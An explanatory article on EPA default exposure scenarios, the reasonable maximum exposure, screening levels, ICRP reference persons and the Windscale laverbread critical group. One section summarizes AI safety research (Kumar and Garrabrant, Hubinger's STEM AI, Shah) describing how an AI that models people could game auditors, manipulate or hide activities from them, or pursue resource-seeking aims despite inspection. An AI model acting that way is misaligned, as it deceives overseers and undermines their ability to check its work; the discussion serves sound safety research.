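# Conservative default exposure scenarios as a replacement for behavioral data

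## What is a default exposure scenario, and why might an AI have to rely on one?

A default exposure scenario is a fixed set of assumptions about how people come into contact with a harmful substance or radiation. Regulators use one when they need to estimate how much of a hazard reaches people but have not studied those people. A typical scenario for polluted groundwater specifies how much water an adult drinks per day, how many days a year they spend at home, and how many years pass before the household moves. Environmental agencies apply such scenarios to contaminated land and new industrial chemicals, and radiation authorities have their own versions.

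If a household well contains 10 micrograms of an industrial solvent per liter, the danger depends on the solvent's toxicity and on how the household uses the water. Toxicologists can estimate toxicity without knowing anything about the household, usually from animal experiments. The amount of solvent people take in depends on their habits. A person who drinks two liters of this water a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years swallows 210 milligrams of solvent. A neighbor with the same water who drinks half a liter a day and moves away after five years swallows less than 9 milligrams. A family that drinks bottled water instead swallows none, but will still breathe some in the shower if the solvent evaporates easily.

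Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2025, with an introductory chapter from 2011) distinguishes exposure from dose. Exposure is contact between a substance and the outside of a person, including openings such as the mouth and nostrils. Dose is the amount that then crosses that boundary and enters the body over a stated period. A dose requires exposure, but exposure can occur without a dose. An exposure factor is a number describing the contact, such as liters of water drunk per day or years lived in one home. Ideally, these numbers come from behavioral data, which are measurements of what people actually do.

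A default is a value or scenario that a regulator sets in advance and uses unless better information is available. It is conservative if it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. Regulators often express how conservative a value is as a percentile. For example, if two liters a day is the 90th percentile of water intake, nine in ten people drink that much or less.

### The intake equation

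Assessors combine these numbers in one equation, which EPA uses for Superfund, the US program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites:

$$\text{Intake} = \frac{C \times CR \times EF \times ED}{BW \times AT}$$

The result is in milligrams of chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. The last column below gives the standard 1991 assumptions for an adult who drinks contaminated water at home, from EPA's *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance*.

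| Term | Meaning | Kind | Drinking-water default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, concentration | Milligrams of chemical per liter | Physical | None: comes from the site |
| CR, contact rate | Liters drunk per day | Behavioral, partly bodily | 2 |
| EF, exposure frequency | Days of contact per year | Behavioral | 350 |
| ED, exposure duration | Years of contact | Behavioral | 30 |
| BW, body weight | Kilograms | Bodily | 70 |
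| AT, averaging time | Days over which the assessor spreads the total | Assessor's choice | 30 years' worth, or 70 for cancer |

For the well, the top line is 0.01 × 2 × 350 × 30, which gives the 210 milligrams. Dividing by 70 kilograms and by the 10,950 days in 30 years gives an intake of about 0.00027 milligrams per kilogram per day. If the solvent causes cancer, the assessor divides by the days in a 70-year life instead and gets about 0.00012. Averaging over a lifetime assumes that a high dose over a short time does the same harm as a correspondingly low dose spread over a lifetime. EPA conceded in its 1989 Superfund manual that this assumption becomes doubtful when exposures are intense and rare. The calculation yields a risk only after the assessor combines the intake with what toxicologists know about the chemical.

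Because the equation multiplies its inputs, an error in a behavioral input throws the result off by the same proportion. If people stay for 60 years instead of the assumed 30, they swallow twice the estimated total, no matter how carefully the chemists measured the water.

EPA groups the terms a little differently from the table. It puts body weight with contact rate, frequency and duration, as variables that describe the exposed population. The table separates body weight because it is a physical trait, while the length of time a family stays in a house depends on how the family lives. The two categories overlap somewhat. A heavier person tends to eat and breathe more, so contact rate depends partly on the body. Even concentration, the one term a chemist can measure, can depend partly on behavior, because it is meant to be the average that people encounter over the whole period. At a site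 with patchy contamination, that average depends on where people walk and dig.

EPA describes two ways to estimate exposure without guessing at people's habits. Investigators can measure the chemical at the point of contact and record how long the contact lasts, or they can work backward from traces in the body, such as lead in blood. Both require access to actual people. The third approach, scenario evaluation, multiplies concentrations by assumed or surveyed habits. A default exposure scenario is a scenario evaluation that uses standing assumptions about those habits.

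Those assumptions have mixed origins. The 30 years in one home was the 90th percentile of time spent at a residence in the data EPA had in 1991, so it came from behavioral data on Americans in general. The two liters of water began as a figure the military used to calculate how many tank trucks it needed. It later proved close to the 90th percentile of water drinking, and it matches the old advice to drink eight glasses a day. The 350 days has the weakest support. EPA staff thought 365 too extreme and searched national travel statistics for how many days people spend away from home, but they found data only on how long pleasure trips last, not on how often people take them. They instead used the common assumption that workers take two weeks of vacation. A default can therefore be a summary of surveys, a convention that a survey happened to support, or a reasonable guess, and the equation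 doesn't show which.

### Why regulators use defaults

The first reason is that the data usually do not exist. In the 1989 manual, EPA noted that assessors generally have no statistics on exposure time at a given site and told them to use reasonable conservative estimates instead. Some data cannot be collected at all, because a Superfund assessment covers future uses of the land as well as present ones. If houses might plausibly be built on an old industrial lot, the assessor is to assume that they will be, even though nobody can yet measure how much water the future residents will drink.

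Defaults also make cases comparable. EPA formed a working group in 1990 because its regional offices were making inconsistent assumptions in Superfund assessments. Two identical wells in different regions could get different risk estimates because the assessors had picked different numbers from the literature. The default values that came out of the group in 1991 were to apply unless someone could clearly justify others with supporting data, and EPA continued to encourage the use of site-specific information.

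Inconsistency can also be deliberate. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of the National Academies' 1994 review of EPA's methods, warned that without uniform guidelines, officials might choose models according to whether regulating a substance looked politically feasible. A published default makes this harder because anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify the change. The warning was mainly about toxicity models, but it applies equally to exposure, since an assessor who can choose any number of years of residence can choose the final risk. The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) likewise called standardized defaults critical to preventing case-by-case manipulation.

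Speed is another reason to use defaults. The 1994 committee judged that there were neither the resources nor the data to fully assess each of 189 listed hazardous air pollutants. It recommended starting with screening calculations that need few resources and err on the side of caution, and doing more work only where those raised a concern. Reviews of new chemicals face the same pressure today. In November 2025, EPA (2025) published the default values it uses to estimate environmental releases of these chemicals and workplace exposures to them. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA* (2025), the agency expects fewer companies to have to rework or resubmit their applications as a result. Many of these defaults concern equipment more than habits. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments*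 (2025) gives as examples the type of container that carries a chemical and the residue left in process equipment before cleaning.

The last reason is a preference for overestimating rather than underestimating. Adam Finkel, a member of the 1994 committee, defended this preference in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Academies' review. In his account, a conservative assessor faced with uncertainty deliberately picks an estimate that is more likely to be too high than too low. He compared this to a traveler leaving for the airport without knowing whether the ticket line will take no time or 20 minutes. The traveler allows for more than the average wait because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early.

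The committee could not agree on this as a principle. Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, argued that EPA should aim for estimates that reflect current scientific understanding. Finkel's proposal covered uncertainty about which scientific theory is right, and did not explicitly extend to differences among people. In Finkel's view, scientists have less special authority on what kind of person an agency should try to protect. This limits how far the proposal applies to exposure defaults, because much of the variation in exposure consists of differences among people. For example, toxicology cannot settle whether to use the 90th or the 99th percentile of water consumption, because that is a decision about whom to leave out.

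### Why an AI might lack behavioral data

A regulator lacks behavioral data because nobody has collected them, but an AI system might lack them because its designers decided to keep them out. The best-known argument for keeping them out is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Most safety research at the time aimed to have such a system learn what people want from their statements, choices and approval. Kumar and Garrabrant used "human models" for what a system learns in this way, and also for models that imitate other parts of human thought or behavior. They wanted more work on systems that do without human models.

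Kumar and Garrabrant's leading concern was the independence of audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI to design a transit system for a new city, test the AI on invented city data, and find that its designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for looking good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may look good partly because of that model. The auditors' judgment is then no longer a separate check, because the AI has in effect already consulted it. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, whose score becomes a weaker measure of understanding as it rises.

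Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that removing human models would not entirely solve the problem. Engineers who repeatedly reject bad-looking designs and rebuild the system will end up selecting designs that fool them. The two thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges directly. The argument also depends on the auditors having only their own judgment to go by. Where they can measure the outcome, as when a laboratory tests the blood of people who drink from a well, they can catch a persuasive but wrong answer sooner.

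The second concern is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can much more easily hide an activity from them or talk them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant described human modeling as very close to manipulation "in design space", meaning that a small departure from the intended design could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

Their third point is about bugs. Even with a sound theory of safe AI, programmers make errors, and how bad the results can get depends on what the faulty system knows. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes a system minimize a quantity it was supposed to maximize. If the quantity has to do with solving puzzles, the system solves them badly, but if it encodes human preferences, the system pursues what people least want. An accurate record of human values could also give outsiders something to threaten if they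 could gain by manipulating the system. Kumar and Garrabrant added two more speculative worries, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral concern and that it might act as an agent with its own aims, though they considered the added risk from the latter small.

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded serious difficulties that bear directly on exposure. A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use, because someone has to turn each useful task into a precise problem that makes no reference to people, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Information about people also leaks in through the tasks themselves. It is hard to describe the task of designing a transit system without some model of its passengers, and even puzzles contain information about whoever wrote them. Imitating human thinking may also be the best route to good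 performance. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case as decisive. They concluded that designers should decide early whether to model humans at all, since a system that does so should do it very well.

A default exposure scenario looks like one answer to the first of these difficulties. Whether a well is safe for the people who live nearby is a question about those people. But once a regulator has set the assumptions at two liters a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years, calculating intake is arithmetic, and a system could do it without knowing how people use water at home.

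Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the general idea into a more definite plan in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He called it "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which let them inspect its internal workings, to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. Such a system might fold proteins or design nanotechnology, with large economic and medical benefits, while being much less able to trick the people around it.

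Hubinger acknowledged that the training goal is not safe in itself, because the systems that score best on scientific problems would, at the limit, probably develop aims that put them at odds with people, such as acquiring resources. The plan therefore relies on inspection to prevent this in practice. But a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects might still build another model that reasons about the rest of the world. It was also unclear in 2020 how well machine learning would do on hard scientific problems compared with language, and a system confined to those problems would be useless for many of the jobs that people want AI to do. Hubinger's sharpest criticism was that STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about humans. It could even make matters worse by speeding up technology without improving the understanding of AI safety.

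A STEM AI could handle the concentration term in the intake equation, for example by modeling how a solvent seeps through gravel toward a well. It might also predict the solvent's toxicity from its structure. Its training doesn't cover contact rate, frequency or duration, so someone would have to supply those values.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection in a 2021 exchange with Garrabrant. Overseers can judge an AI by its results alone, or they can also examine the reasoning behind the results and train the system to reason in ways they approve of. Shah thought the second kind of oversight could add a great deal of safety. But a system trained to reason in ways that satisfy human judges will pick up information about those judges. A strict ban on human models therefore rules out human oversight of the system's reasoning, which removes one of the main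 protections against a system that gets good results for bad reasons.

Garrabrant largely accepted the tradeoff but drew a different lesson, suggesting that a system with no human models at all could be easier to police, because it might be feasible to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but not harmless modeling of people from manipulation. The two risks differ in kind, and both deserved work. Shah still considered the approach unlikely to succeed, and preferred to treat human modeling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task, with physics needing little of it and marketing a lot. Exposure assessment falls awkwardly between physics and marketing, because it involves both physical processes in the ground and people's use of tap water.

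These proposals are part of the idea's history, since developers train today's leading AI systems on human text, the kind of material that Kumar and Garrabrant expected to produce models of people. A general-purpose AI without such models remains hypothetical. If someone built one and asked it about the well, it would be in much the same position as a regulator with a water sample and no survey. In both cases, the question is whether fixed assumptions about people can replace knowledge of them.

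## How is a reasonable maximum exposure calculated?

EPA chose the defaults in the intake equation to describe the reasonable maximum exposure (RME). EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), which introduced this approach, defines the RME as the highest exposure reasonably expected to occur at a site. EPA bases Superfund cleanup decisions on the RME, both for people who use the land now and for those who might use it later.

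Before 1989, assessors generally calculated two exposures, an average and an upper bound. The gap between them gave some idea of how uncertain the estimates were. EPA stopped using this approach because the upper bound could exceed any possible exposure, and the average was lower than what much of the population might experience. The reasonable maximum exposure (RME) is a single case, well above the average but still possible.

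Assessors calculate a reasonable maximum exposure for each pathway, such as drinking well water or breathing solvent vapor in the shower. If the same people face several pathways, their combined exposure must also be a reasonable maximum, so assessors shouldn't add up the highest exposures from every pathway unless one person could plausibly experience them all.

### Which inputs are high and which are average

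EPA's rules for calculating a reasonable maximum exposure (RME) set some inputs high and others at the average, so that the overall result is high but believable.

The assessor starts with the average concentration, because nobody is likely to encounter the highest concentration every day for decades. But a few samples give only a rough estimate of the true average, so EPA uses the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the mean, a value calculated to fall below the true average only about one time in twenty. Suppose ten samples from a well average 4 micrograms per liter, with a standard deviation of 2. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the limit is about 5.2. With only four samples and the same average and standard deviation, it is about 6.4. Fewer samples give a higher limit, so the rule errs on the side of caution without any information about people. When the data are so scattered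 that the limit exceeds the highest measurement, the assessor uses the highest measurement instead.

EPA asks for the 95th percentile of the contact rate, such as liters drunk per day, or the 90th if the 95th is not available. If there are no statistics, the assessor estimates a value that should be close to the 95th percentile. The same rule applies to the frequency and duration of contact where data exist. EPA accepted the 30-year figure for time in one home but added that a full lifetime of 70 years might suit some sites better.

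EPA uses an average for body weight. The equation divides by weight, so a lighter person gets a higher result, and a strict worst case would pair the largest water intake with the smallest body. EPA rejected this pairing as unreasonable because the smallest person is unlikely to drink the most. It also rejected pairing the 95th percentile of intake with the 95th percentile of weight, since a smaller person could take in more per kilogram. EPA chose the average as a compromise that it believed would give the best estimate of the RME. For similar reasons, it uses the median for the area of exposed skin, which is closely tied to body weight.

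This reasoning relies on the fact that people who drink more tend to weigh more. So the RME includes knowledge of human behavior both in the individual numbers and in the rule for combining them. EPA defended the rule as plausible but cited no survey of how intake and weight vary together.

EPA also admitted that numbers alone cannot determine what is "reasonable" without professional judgment. Some of that judgment is about how the land will be used. Homes might well replace an old factory near city housing, but recreation might be the more likely future use of a factory site in a remote area with little growth. The assessor then works out what people do in each setting, which EPA described as basically a "common sense" evaluation that relies on no specific data sources. The site's project manager can also approve different values.

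### The drinking-water calculation

It helps to separate the site from the people. Leaving concentration out of the intake equation gives the amount of water that each kilogram of body weight receives per day, averaged over a lifetime. With the 1991 defaults and a 70-year life of 25,550 days, this is:

$$\frac{2 \times 350 \times 30}{70 \times 25{,}550} = 0.0117 \text{ liters per kilogram per day}$$

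The assessor then multiplies by the concentration. At 0.005 milligrams per liter, the federal drinking-water limit for benzene and several common solvents, the intake is about 0.000059 milligrams per kilogram per day.

In 2014, EPA raised the default adult water intake to 2.5 liters a day and body weight to 80 kilograms, and cut the time in one home to 26 years. It kept the 350 days and the 70-year lifetime. The same calculation now gives 0.0111 liters per kilogram per day, and an intake of about 0.000056 milligrams per kilogram per day at the same concentration. In the newer data, Americans drank more water but also weighed more and stayed in one home for less time, so the result fell by only 5 percent.

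This version treats the resident as an adult throughout. The 2014 defaults actually divide the 26 years into six as a child and 20 as an adult. A young child drinks less than an adult but much more per kilogram, so the division matters:

$$\frac{1}{25{,}550}\left(\frac{0.78 \times 350 \times 6}{15} + \frac{2.5 \times 350 \times 20}{80}\right) = 0.0128$$

| | Before 2014 | Since 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
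| Water, adult (liters per day) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Water, child under 6 (liters per day) | 1 | 0.78 |
| Days per year | 350 | 350 |
| Years in one home | 30 | 26 |
| Adult weight (kg) | 70 | 80 |
| Child weight (kg) | 15 | 15 |
| Lifetime for averaging cancer risk (years) | 70 | 70 |
| Result, adult only (liters per kg per day) | 0.0117 | 0.0111 |
| Result with six childhood years | 0.0149 | 0.0128 |

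Including childhood raises the current result by about 15 percent. It also increases the drop caused by the 2014 update from 5 percent to 14 percent, mainly because the new figure for children's water intake is lower.

### The average person and the worst-placed person

A central tendency exposure describes an ordinary person by using average or median values for people's habits. EPA returned to this idea in the 1990s, when it began asking for a central estimate alongside the high one, but it still based Superfund decisions on the RME. *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996), a study for the US Department of Energy, used an average water intake of 1.26 liters a day. Combining that intake with nine years in one home, the median in the 1989 manual, and keeping the other 1991 values gives 0.0022 liters per kilogram per day,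 about a fifth of the RME.

The maximally exposed individual is an older device, best known from air pollution. In its classic form, this is a hypothetical person who spends 24 hours a day for 70 years at the spot where a model predicts the highest concentration. The drinking-water equivalent would be someone who drinks two liters from the same well every day of a 70-year life. That gives 0.0286 liters per kilogram per day, nearly two and a half times the RME. (The "reasonably maximally exposed individual" in the rules for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site has a similar name but a different construction.)

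The RME differs from the maximally exposed individual, who need not resemble any real person, mainly in that it has to stay within the range of possible exposures. The distinction isn't sharp, since EPA allowed assessors to use a 70-year residence for the RME where it seemed appropriate. Dawoud and Purucker described EPA's aim as protecting 90 to 95 percent of the people who might be exposed. Multiplying several high inputs can push the result past that target.

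### Where three of the numbers came from

The defaults can replace a survey of the people at a site because they are based on earlier surveys or measurements of other people.

The share of people that a default value covers depends on the survey it is compared with, and water intake is the clearest case. The old default of two liters a day, which began as a military planning number, falls at about the 88th percentile in the distribution that Dawoud and Purucker used. The current default of 2.5 liters is the 90th percentile for adults aged 21 and over, excluding people who drank none of the water in question. Including them would lower the figure. In the older distribution, 2.5 liters would have been at about the 95th percentile.

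The number of years in one home comes from housing surveys. The 26 years now used is the 90th percentile of current residence time, which is how long people had already lived in their homes when surveyed. Many of them will stay longer. EPA acknowledged a similar problem in 1989, when it cautioned that its residence figures might underestimate actual stays because of the data behind them. Such surveys are also biased in the other direction, because on any given day they are more likely to find people in the middle of a long stay than a short one.

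National figures also average over large differences between groups. In a 1992 analysis used by Dawoud and Purucker, Israeli and colleagues combined housing surveys with a model of how often households move. They estimated the average total stay at 2.4 years for renters, 11.4 years for owners and 17.3 years for farm households, although the farm figure was very uncertain. The average for all households was only 4.6 years. This is lower than EPA's nine-year median partly because it counts every short stay, whereas a survey of current residents misses most of them. An assessor who knew only that the people near a well were farmers would have reason to question a national default.

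The third number is the amount of soil that young children swallow, mostly by putting dirty hands and objects in their mouths. Parents can't report this in a questionnaire, so EPA based its 1989 figure of 200 milligrams a day mainly on fecal tracer studies. Researchers test children's stools for elements such as aluminum and silicon, which are common in soil but which the body barely absorbs. They subtract what came from food and medicine, then calculate how much soil would account for the rest. The figure includes indoor dust, but EPA excluded children with pica, who eat unusually large amounts of soil or other things that aren't food.

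In 1989, EPA called 200 milligrams representative of children's long-term average daily intake. Its 2014 update kept the number but described it as an upper bound. These descriptions are compatible if "average" refers to one child's intake over many days rather than to the average child. But a reader could easily take the number as typical in one document and high in the other. A 1987 estimate that Dawoud and Purucker used put the average child at 100 milligrams a day and the most exposed child at 500.

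### How EPA revises the defaults

When EPA issued its standard defaults in 1991, it promised to modify them as new data became available. It changed a few values in the meantime, but the first general revision came 23 years later. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Update of Standard Default Exposure Factors* (2015) attributes the revision to the 2011 edition of the agency's *Exposure Factors Handbook*, which summarizes studies of how people eat, drink and spend their time. EPA had published earlier editions in 1989 and 1997. After the 2011 edition appeared, state officials, companies and other parts of the agency asked whether its figures applied to Superfund. A working group of EPA risk assessors reviewed the figures and agreed on changes by consensus.

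The handbook recommended 33 years, the 95th percentile, for time in one home. The group chose 26 years, the 90th percentile, because the 1991 figure had also been a 90th percentile and it wanted to keep the "historic mix of upper-bound and mid-range values". It did the same for water. In the adult-only calculation, the choice of percentile mattered more than two decades of new data. Using 33 years would have raised the result by 27 percent, whereas all the changes the group made lowered it by 5 percent.

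The 1989 manual specified the 95th percentile where statistics were available and allowed the 90th as a fallback. By 2014 the 95th was available for both inputs, but in these cases the group departed from the manual's rule to stay consistent with the 1991 defaults. That may be defensible, since multiplying several 95th percentiles could give an implausibly high result, but EPA's stated reason was consistency with past practice.

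EPA left other values unchanged. The handbook gave no figure for days at home per year, so EPA kept 350. The handbook recommended replacing the 70-year lifetime with 78 years, which would have lowered calculated cancer intakes by about 10 percent, but EPA kept 70 while it reconsidered that recommendation. EPA also still assumes that people who drink contaminated water at work drink half of their daily intake there. It introduced this assumption in 1991 as a stopgap until data became available, and in 2015 applied it to the new water figure to get 1.25 liters.

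EPA dropped its national defaults for eating fish and homegrown produce. The earlier list had set them at 54 grams of fish, 42 grams of homegrown fruit and 80 grams of homegrown vegetables a day. The working group found that these habits vary too much from place to place for a single cautious number to be good enough, and told assessors to use local values for highly exposed groups.

### From the RME to screening and removal levels

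Most people who use these defaults look up a concentration in a table and never see the intake equation. EPA produces the table by running the calculation backward. It fixes an acceptable level of risk, assumes an RME, and solves for the concentration that would produce that risk.

For example, the insecticide acephate has a reference dose, the daily intake that EPA considers unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime, of 0.0003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For effects other than cancer, EPA bases the drinking-water screening level on a young child and averages only over the years of exposure. A 15-kilogram child who drinks 0.78 liters a day for 350 days a year takes in about 0.05 liters per kilogram per day. Dividing 0.0003 by 0.05 gives 0.006 milligrams per liter, or 6 micrograms per liter, which matches the entry in EPA's *Regional Screening Level (RSL) Resident Tapwater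 Table* (2024). Under the old assumption that a child drinks one liter a day, the level would have been 4.7 micrograms per liter, so revising this one estimate of children's habits raised it by 28 percent without any new information about the chemical.

EPA publishes these tables on its *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* website. They combine three formerly separate regional tables and now serve all of the agency's regions. They use a cancer risk of one in a million and a hazard quotient of 1, meaning an intake equal to the reference dose. EPA also publishes a version with a hazard quotient of 0.1. A site generally needs no further study or action under Superfund if concentrations are below the screening levels. Investigators may need to look more closely if concentrations are higher, but EPA stresses that the levels are not cleanup standards.

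EPA's *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs) User's Guide* describes a second set of tables, which help officials decide whether a site needs a removal action, a short-term cleanup in response to an imminent and substantial threat. These tables use the same RME assumptions about people but higher target risks, about one in 10,000 for cancer and a hazard quotient of up to 3. For a chemical that causes cancer, the removal level is therefore roughly 100 times the screening level, and for acephate it would be about 18 micrograms per liter.

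EPA usually updates both sets of tables about every six months, according to its *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs) Frequent Questions*. Most of these updates concern toxicity. Between November 2018 and November 2024, EPA logged dozens of new toxicity values but no change to the resident's water intake, body weight or years in one home. In July 2026, North Carolina's environmental agency noted in its *What's New* that EPA had not revised the screening levels since November 2024, so the 2014 defaults remain current.

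States build on the federal numbers. North Carolina normally revises its soil tables and risk calculator after each federal update. Delaware bases its groundwater screening levels mainly on EPA's tap-water levels (DNREC, *HSCA Screening Level Table Guidance*, 2025) but uses the legal drinking-water limit where that is stricter. States also set defaults for situations that the federal tables don't cover. In 2024, North Carolina cut its assumed recreational exposure on contaminated land from 195 to 150 days a year, partly to reflect likely human behavior.

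Old assumptions can also remain in state rules after EPA revises them. A 2024 copy of the Texas Administrative Code's *Standard Exposure Factors* still listed two liters, 350 days, 30 years and 70 kilograms, a decade after EPA had replaced three of the four.

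## Who are the standard persons of radiation protection?

Radiation authorities can rarely measure the dose that members of the public receive, so they calculate it for two kinds of standard person. The reference person is an idealized human body with fixed anatomy and physiology. Assessors use it to calculate the dose from an intake of radioactive material or from time spent in a radiation field. The critical group, and the representative person who replaced it in 2006, describe what the most exposed people near a source eat and where they spend their time. A dose calculation needs both the body and the habits. In EPA's intake equation, the reference person would supply the body weight, and the critical group would supply the liters, days and years.

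Both devices come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent network of specialists. Its advice isn't binding, but *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) notes that virtually all national regulations and international standards in the field follow that advice.

### From Reference Man to a set of reference bodies

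Physiologists were already using a 70-kilogram "standard man" in the 1920s, according to *The reference individual of radiation protection*. In 1949, health physicists from the United States, Britain and Canada met at Chalk River and adopted it so that they could compare their estimates of doses from radioactive material inside the body. They specified the masses of 25 organs and tissues, the body's content of 15 elements, and how much water the body takes in and gives off. ICRP adopted the standard man in 1959.

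His successor, Reference Man, dates from 1974 and appeared in ICRP's *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (1975). He is a Caucasian between 20 and 30 years old who weighs 70 kilograms, is 170 centimeters tall, lives in a moderate climate and is "Western European or North American in habitat and custom". The definition includes his way of life because diet and climate affect how much water a person drinks and which elements build up in the tissues. The 1975 report also included data on women, but the young man became the standard. The University of Groningen's *Reference man*, a page from its radiation-protection school, warns that he is based on statistics for healthy young men and that a real person's values may differ greatly.

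ICRP later replaced this one man with a set of reference individuals. *Reference values for basic human anatomical and physiological characteristics* gives values for both sexes at six ages: newborn, 1, 5, 10 and 15 years, and adult. The data still came from Western Europeans and North Americans, because researchers had studied those populations well.

In 2007, ICRP also changed how it represents the adult body. Assessors had previously used mathematical models. ICRP now uses two computational phantoms, one male and one female, which are digital bodies built from medical scans.

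### How a reference body turns an intake into a dose

Suppose someone eats a fish that contains radioactive cesium. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The assessor expresses the intake in becquerels. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.
2. A model of the body's chemistry predicts which organs the cesium reaches and how long it stays there. This gives the number of decays in each organ.
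3. The phantom shows how much energy those decays deposit in each organ. Energy divided by the organ's mass is the absorbed dose, in grays (joules per kilogram).
4. Some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others, so the assessor multiplies by a radiation weighting factor. The result is the equivalent dose, in sieverts.
5. For adults, the assessor averages the equivalent doses to the male and female bodies, organ by organ.
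6. The assessor multiplies each average by a tissue weighting factor, which reflects how much that organ contributes to the total harm, and adds up the results. The sum is the effective dose.

In symbols, with $H_T$ for the equivalent dose to organ $T$ and $w_T$ for its weighting factor, the last two steps are:

$$E = \sum_T w_T \left( \frac{H_T^{\text{male}} + H_T^{\text{female}}}{2} \right)$$

Some radioactive substances stay in the body for years, so the calculation covers the 50 years after an adult's intake, or the years up to age 70 for a child. ICRP publishes the result as a dose coefficient, in sieverts per becquerel, which an assessor multiplies by the intake to get the dose. ICRP estimates the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5 percent per sievert. By that estimate, a dose of 1 millisievert, the annual limit for the public in Britain, carries a risk of about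 1 in 20,000.

For regulatory purposes, ICRP treats the reference models and their values as exact, although it acknowledges that they are uncertain. It also warns that the effective dose is calculated for a reference person "and not for an individual", and advises against using it to investigate what happened to a particular person.

### The dispute over a male standard

The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a US group led by Arjun Makhijani, campaigned against Reference Man. IEER's *The Use of Reference Man in Radiation Protection Standards and Guidance* (2009) said that his use was pervasive, even in rules meant to protect the general public, and that it was scientifically inappropriate because the vast majority of people are not young white men. IEER argued that calculations based on him underestimate the dose to children in many situations and to women in some,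 and therefore their cancer risk.

Physics supports much of this, because the same energy produces a larger absorbed dose in a child's smaller organ. The size of the effect depends on the substance, partly because children's bodies clear some elements faster. Age matters mainly when the material is inside the body. For radiation from outside, ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), a consultation draft, found little variation in dose with age.

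ICRP's 2007 recommendations, which predate IEER's report, partly answer its criticism. They average the male and female bodies and use tissue weighting factors meant for a population of both sexes and all ages. For the public, the 2005 draft proposed separate calculations for a 1-year-old, a 10-year-old and an adult, to represent everyone up to age 70. The youngest group covers only the first six years of life, when the body changes fastest, because including older children would dilute the dose estimates for infants. But ICRP noted in 2007 that most countries still followed its 1990 recommendations, which helps explain why IEER found Reference Man in use almost everywhere two years later.

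With averaging, the standard adult is no longer a man, but the average can still understate the risk to women. If an organ receives 1.0 millisievert in the male body and 1.4 in the female, the average is 1.2, which is a seventh too low for the woman. If women develop more cancers per sievert than men, a factor averaged over both sexes also hides that difference. ICRP holds that effective dose is meant for planning and for checking compliance with limits, not for judging one person's risk. This is a coherent defense of the average, but it doesn't settle whether a limit based on the average protects women as well as men. ICRP began reviewing the 2007 recommendations in 2021 and has not yet replaced them, so the averaged person remains its standard.

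### The laverbread eaters

Calculating a dose from a dose coefficient requires an intake, and estimating intake requires knowing what people eat. British scientists learned this in the 1950s at Windscale, a nuclear site on the Cumberland coast now called Sellafield. The government planned to discharge liquid waste from the plant into the Irish Sea. In 1947 its fisheries department set up a laboratory in Lowestoft, which first studied how much radiation fish could tolerate and when they would become hazardous to eat.

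Discharges began in May 1952. According to Hunt's *Radioactivity Studies in Lowestoft* (1997), the scientists kept them low and regarded them as experimental. It then became clear that *Porphyra*, an edible seaweed that strongly absorbs ruthenium-106, was an important route of exposure. Harvesters gathered it in Cumberland and sent it to South Wales to be made into a food called laverbread, so the people most exposed through the seaweed were far from the discharges.

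The surveys identified a critical group of about 100 laverbread eaters. *Marine disposal of radioactive wastes* (Woodhead, 1980) puts their consumption at 160 grams of laverbread a day, which contains about 80 grams of seaweed, and shows how the fisheries ministry derived a discharge limit from this figure. The calculation uses curies, an older unit equal to 37 billion decays per second, and picocuries, which are trillionths of a curie.

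Under ICRP's standards at the time, a person could take in 22,000 picocuries of ruthenium-106 a day before the large intestine reached its dose limit. For someone who ate 80 grams of seaweed a day, that allowed 275 picocuries per gram. Monitoring had shown that a discharge of 1,000 curies a month put about 57 picocuries into each gram of seaweed. Discharges could therefore be 4.8 times as large (275/57), or about 58,000 curies a year. The authorized limit was 60,000. For strontium-90 and for substances that emit alpha particles, the authorized limits were less than a tenth of what the same method would have allowed, so ruthenium in seaweed was the tightest constraint.

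The limit depended directly on the survey, so if the critical group had eaten half as much laverbread, the same arithmetic would have allowed twice the discharge. The calculation also assumed, as a deliberate precaution, that all the laverbread came from Windscale seaweed, although the makers used seaweed from other places too. In 1971 the plant discharged 61 percent of the authorized amount. Under that assumption, the critical group would have received very roughly 60 percent of the dose limit, but Woodhead estimated that it actually received 8 percent.

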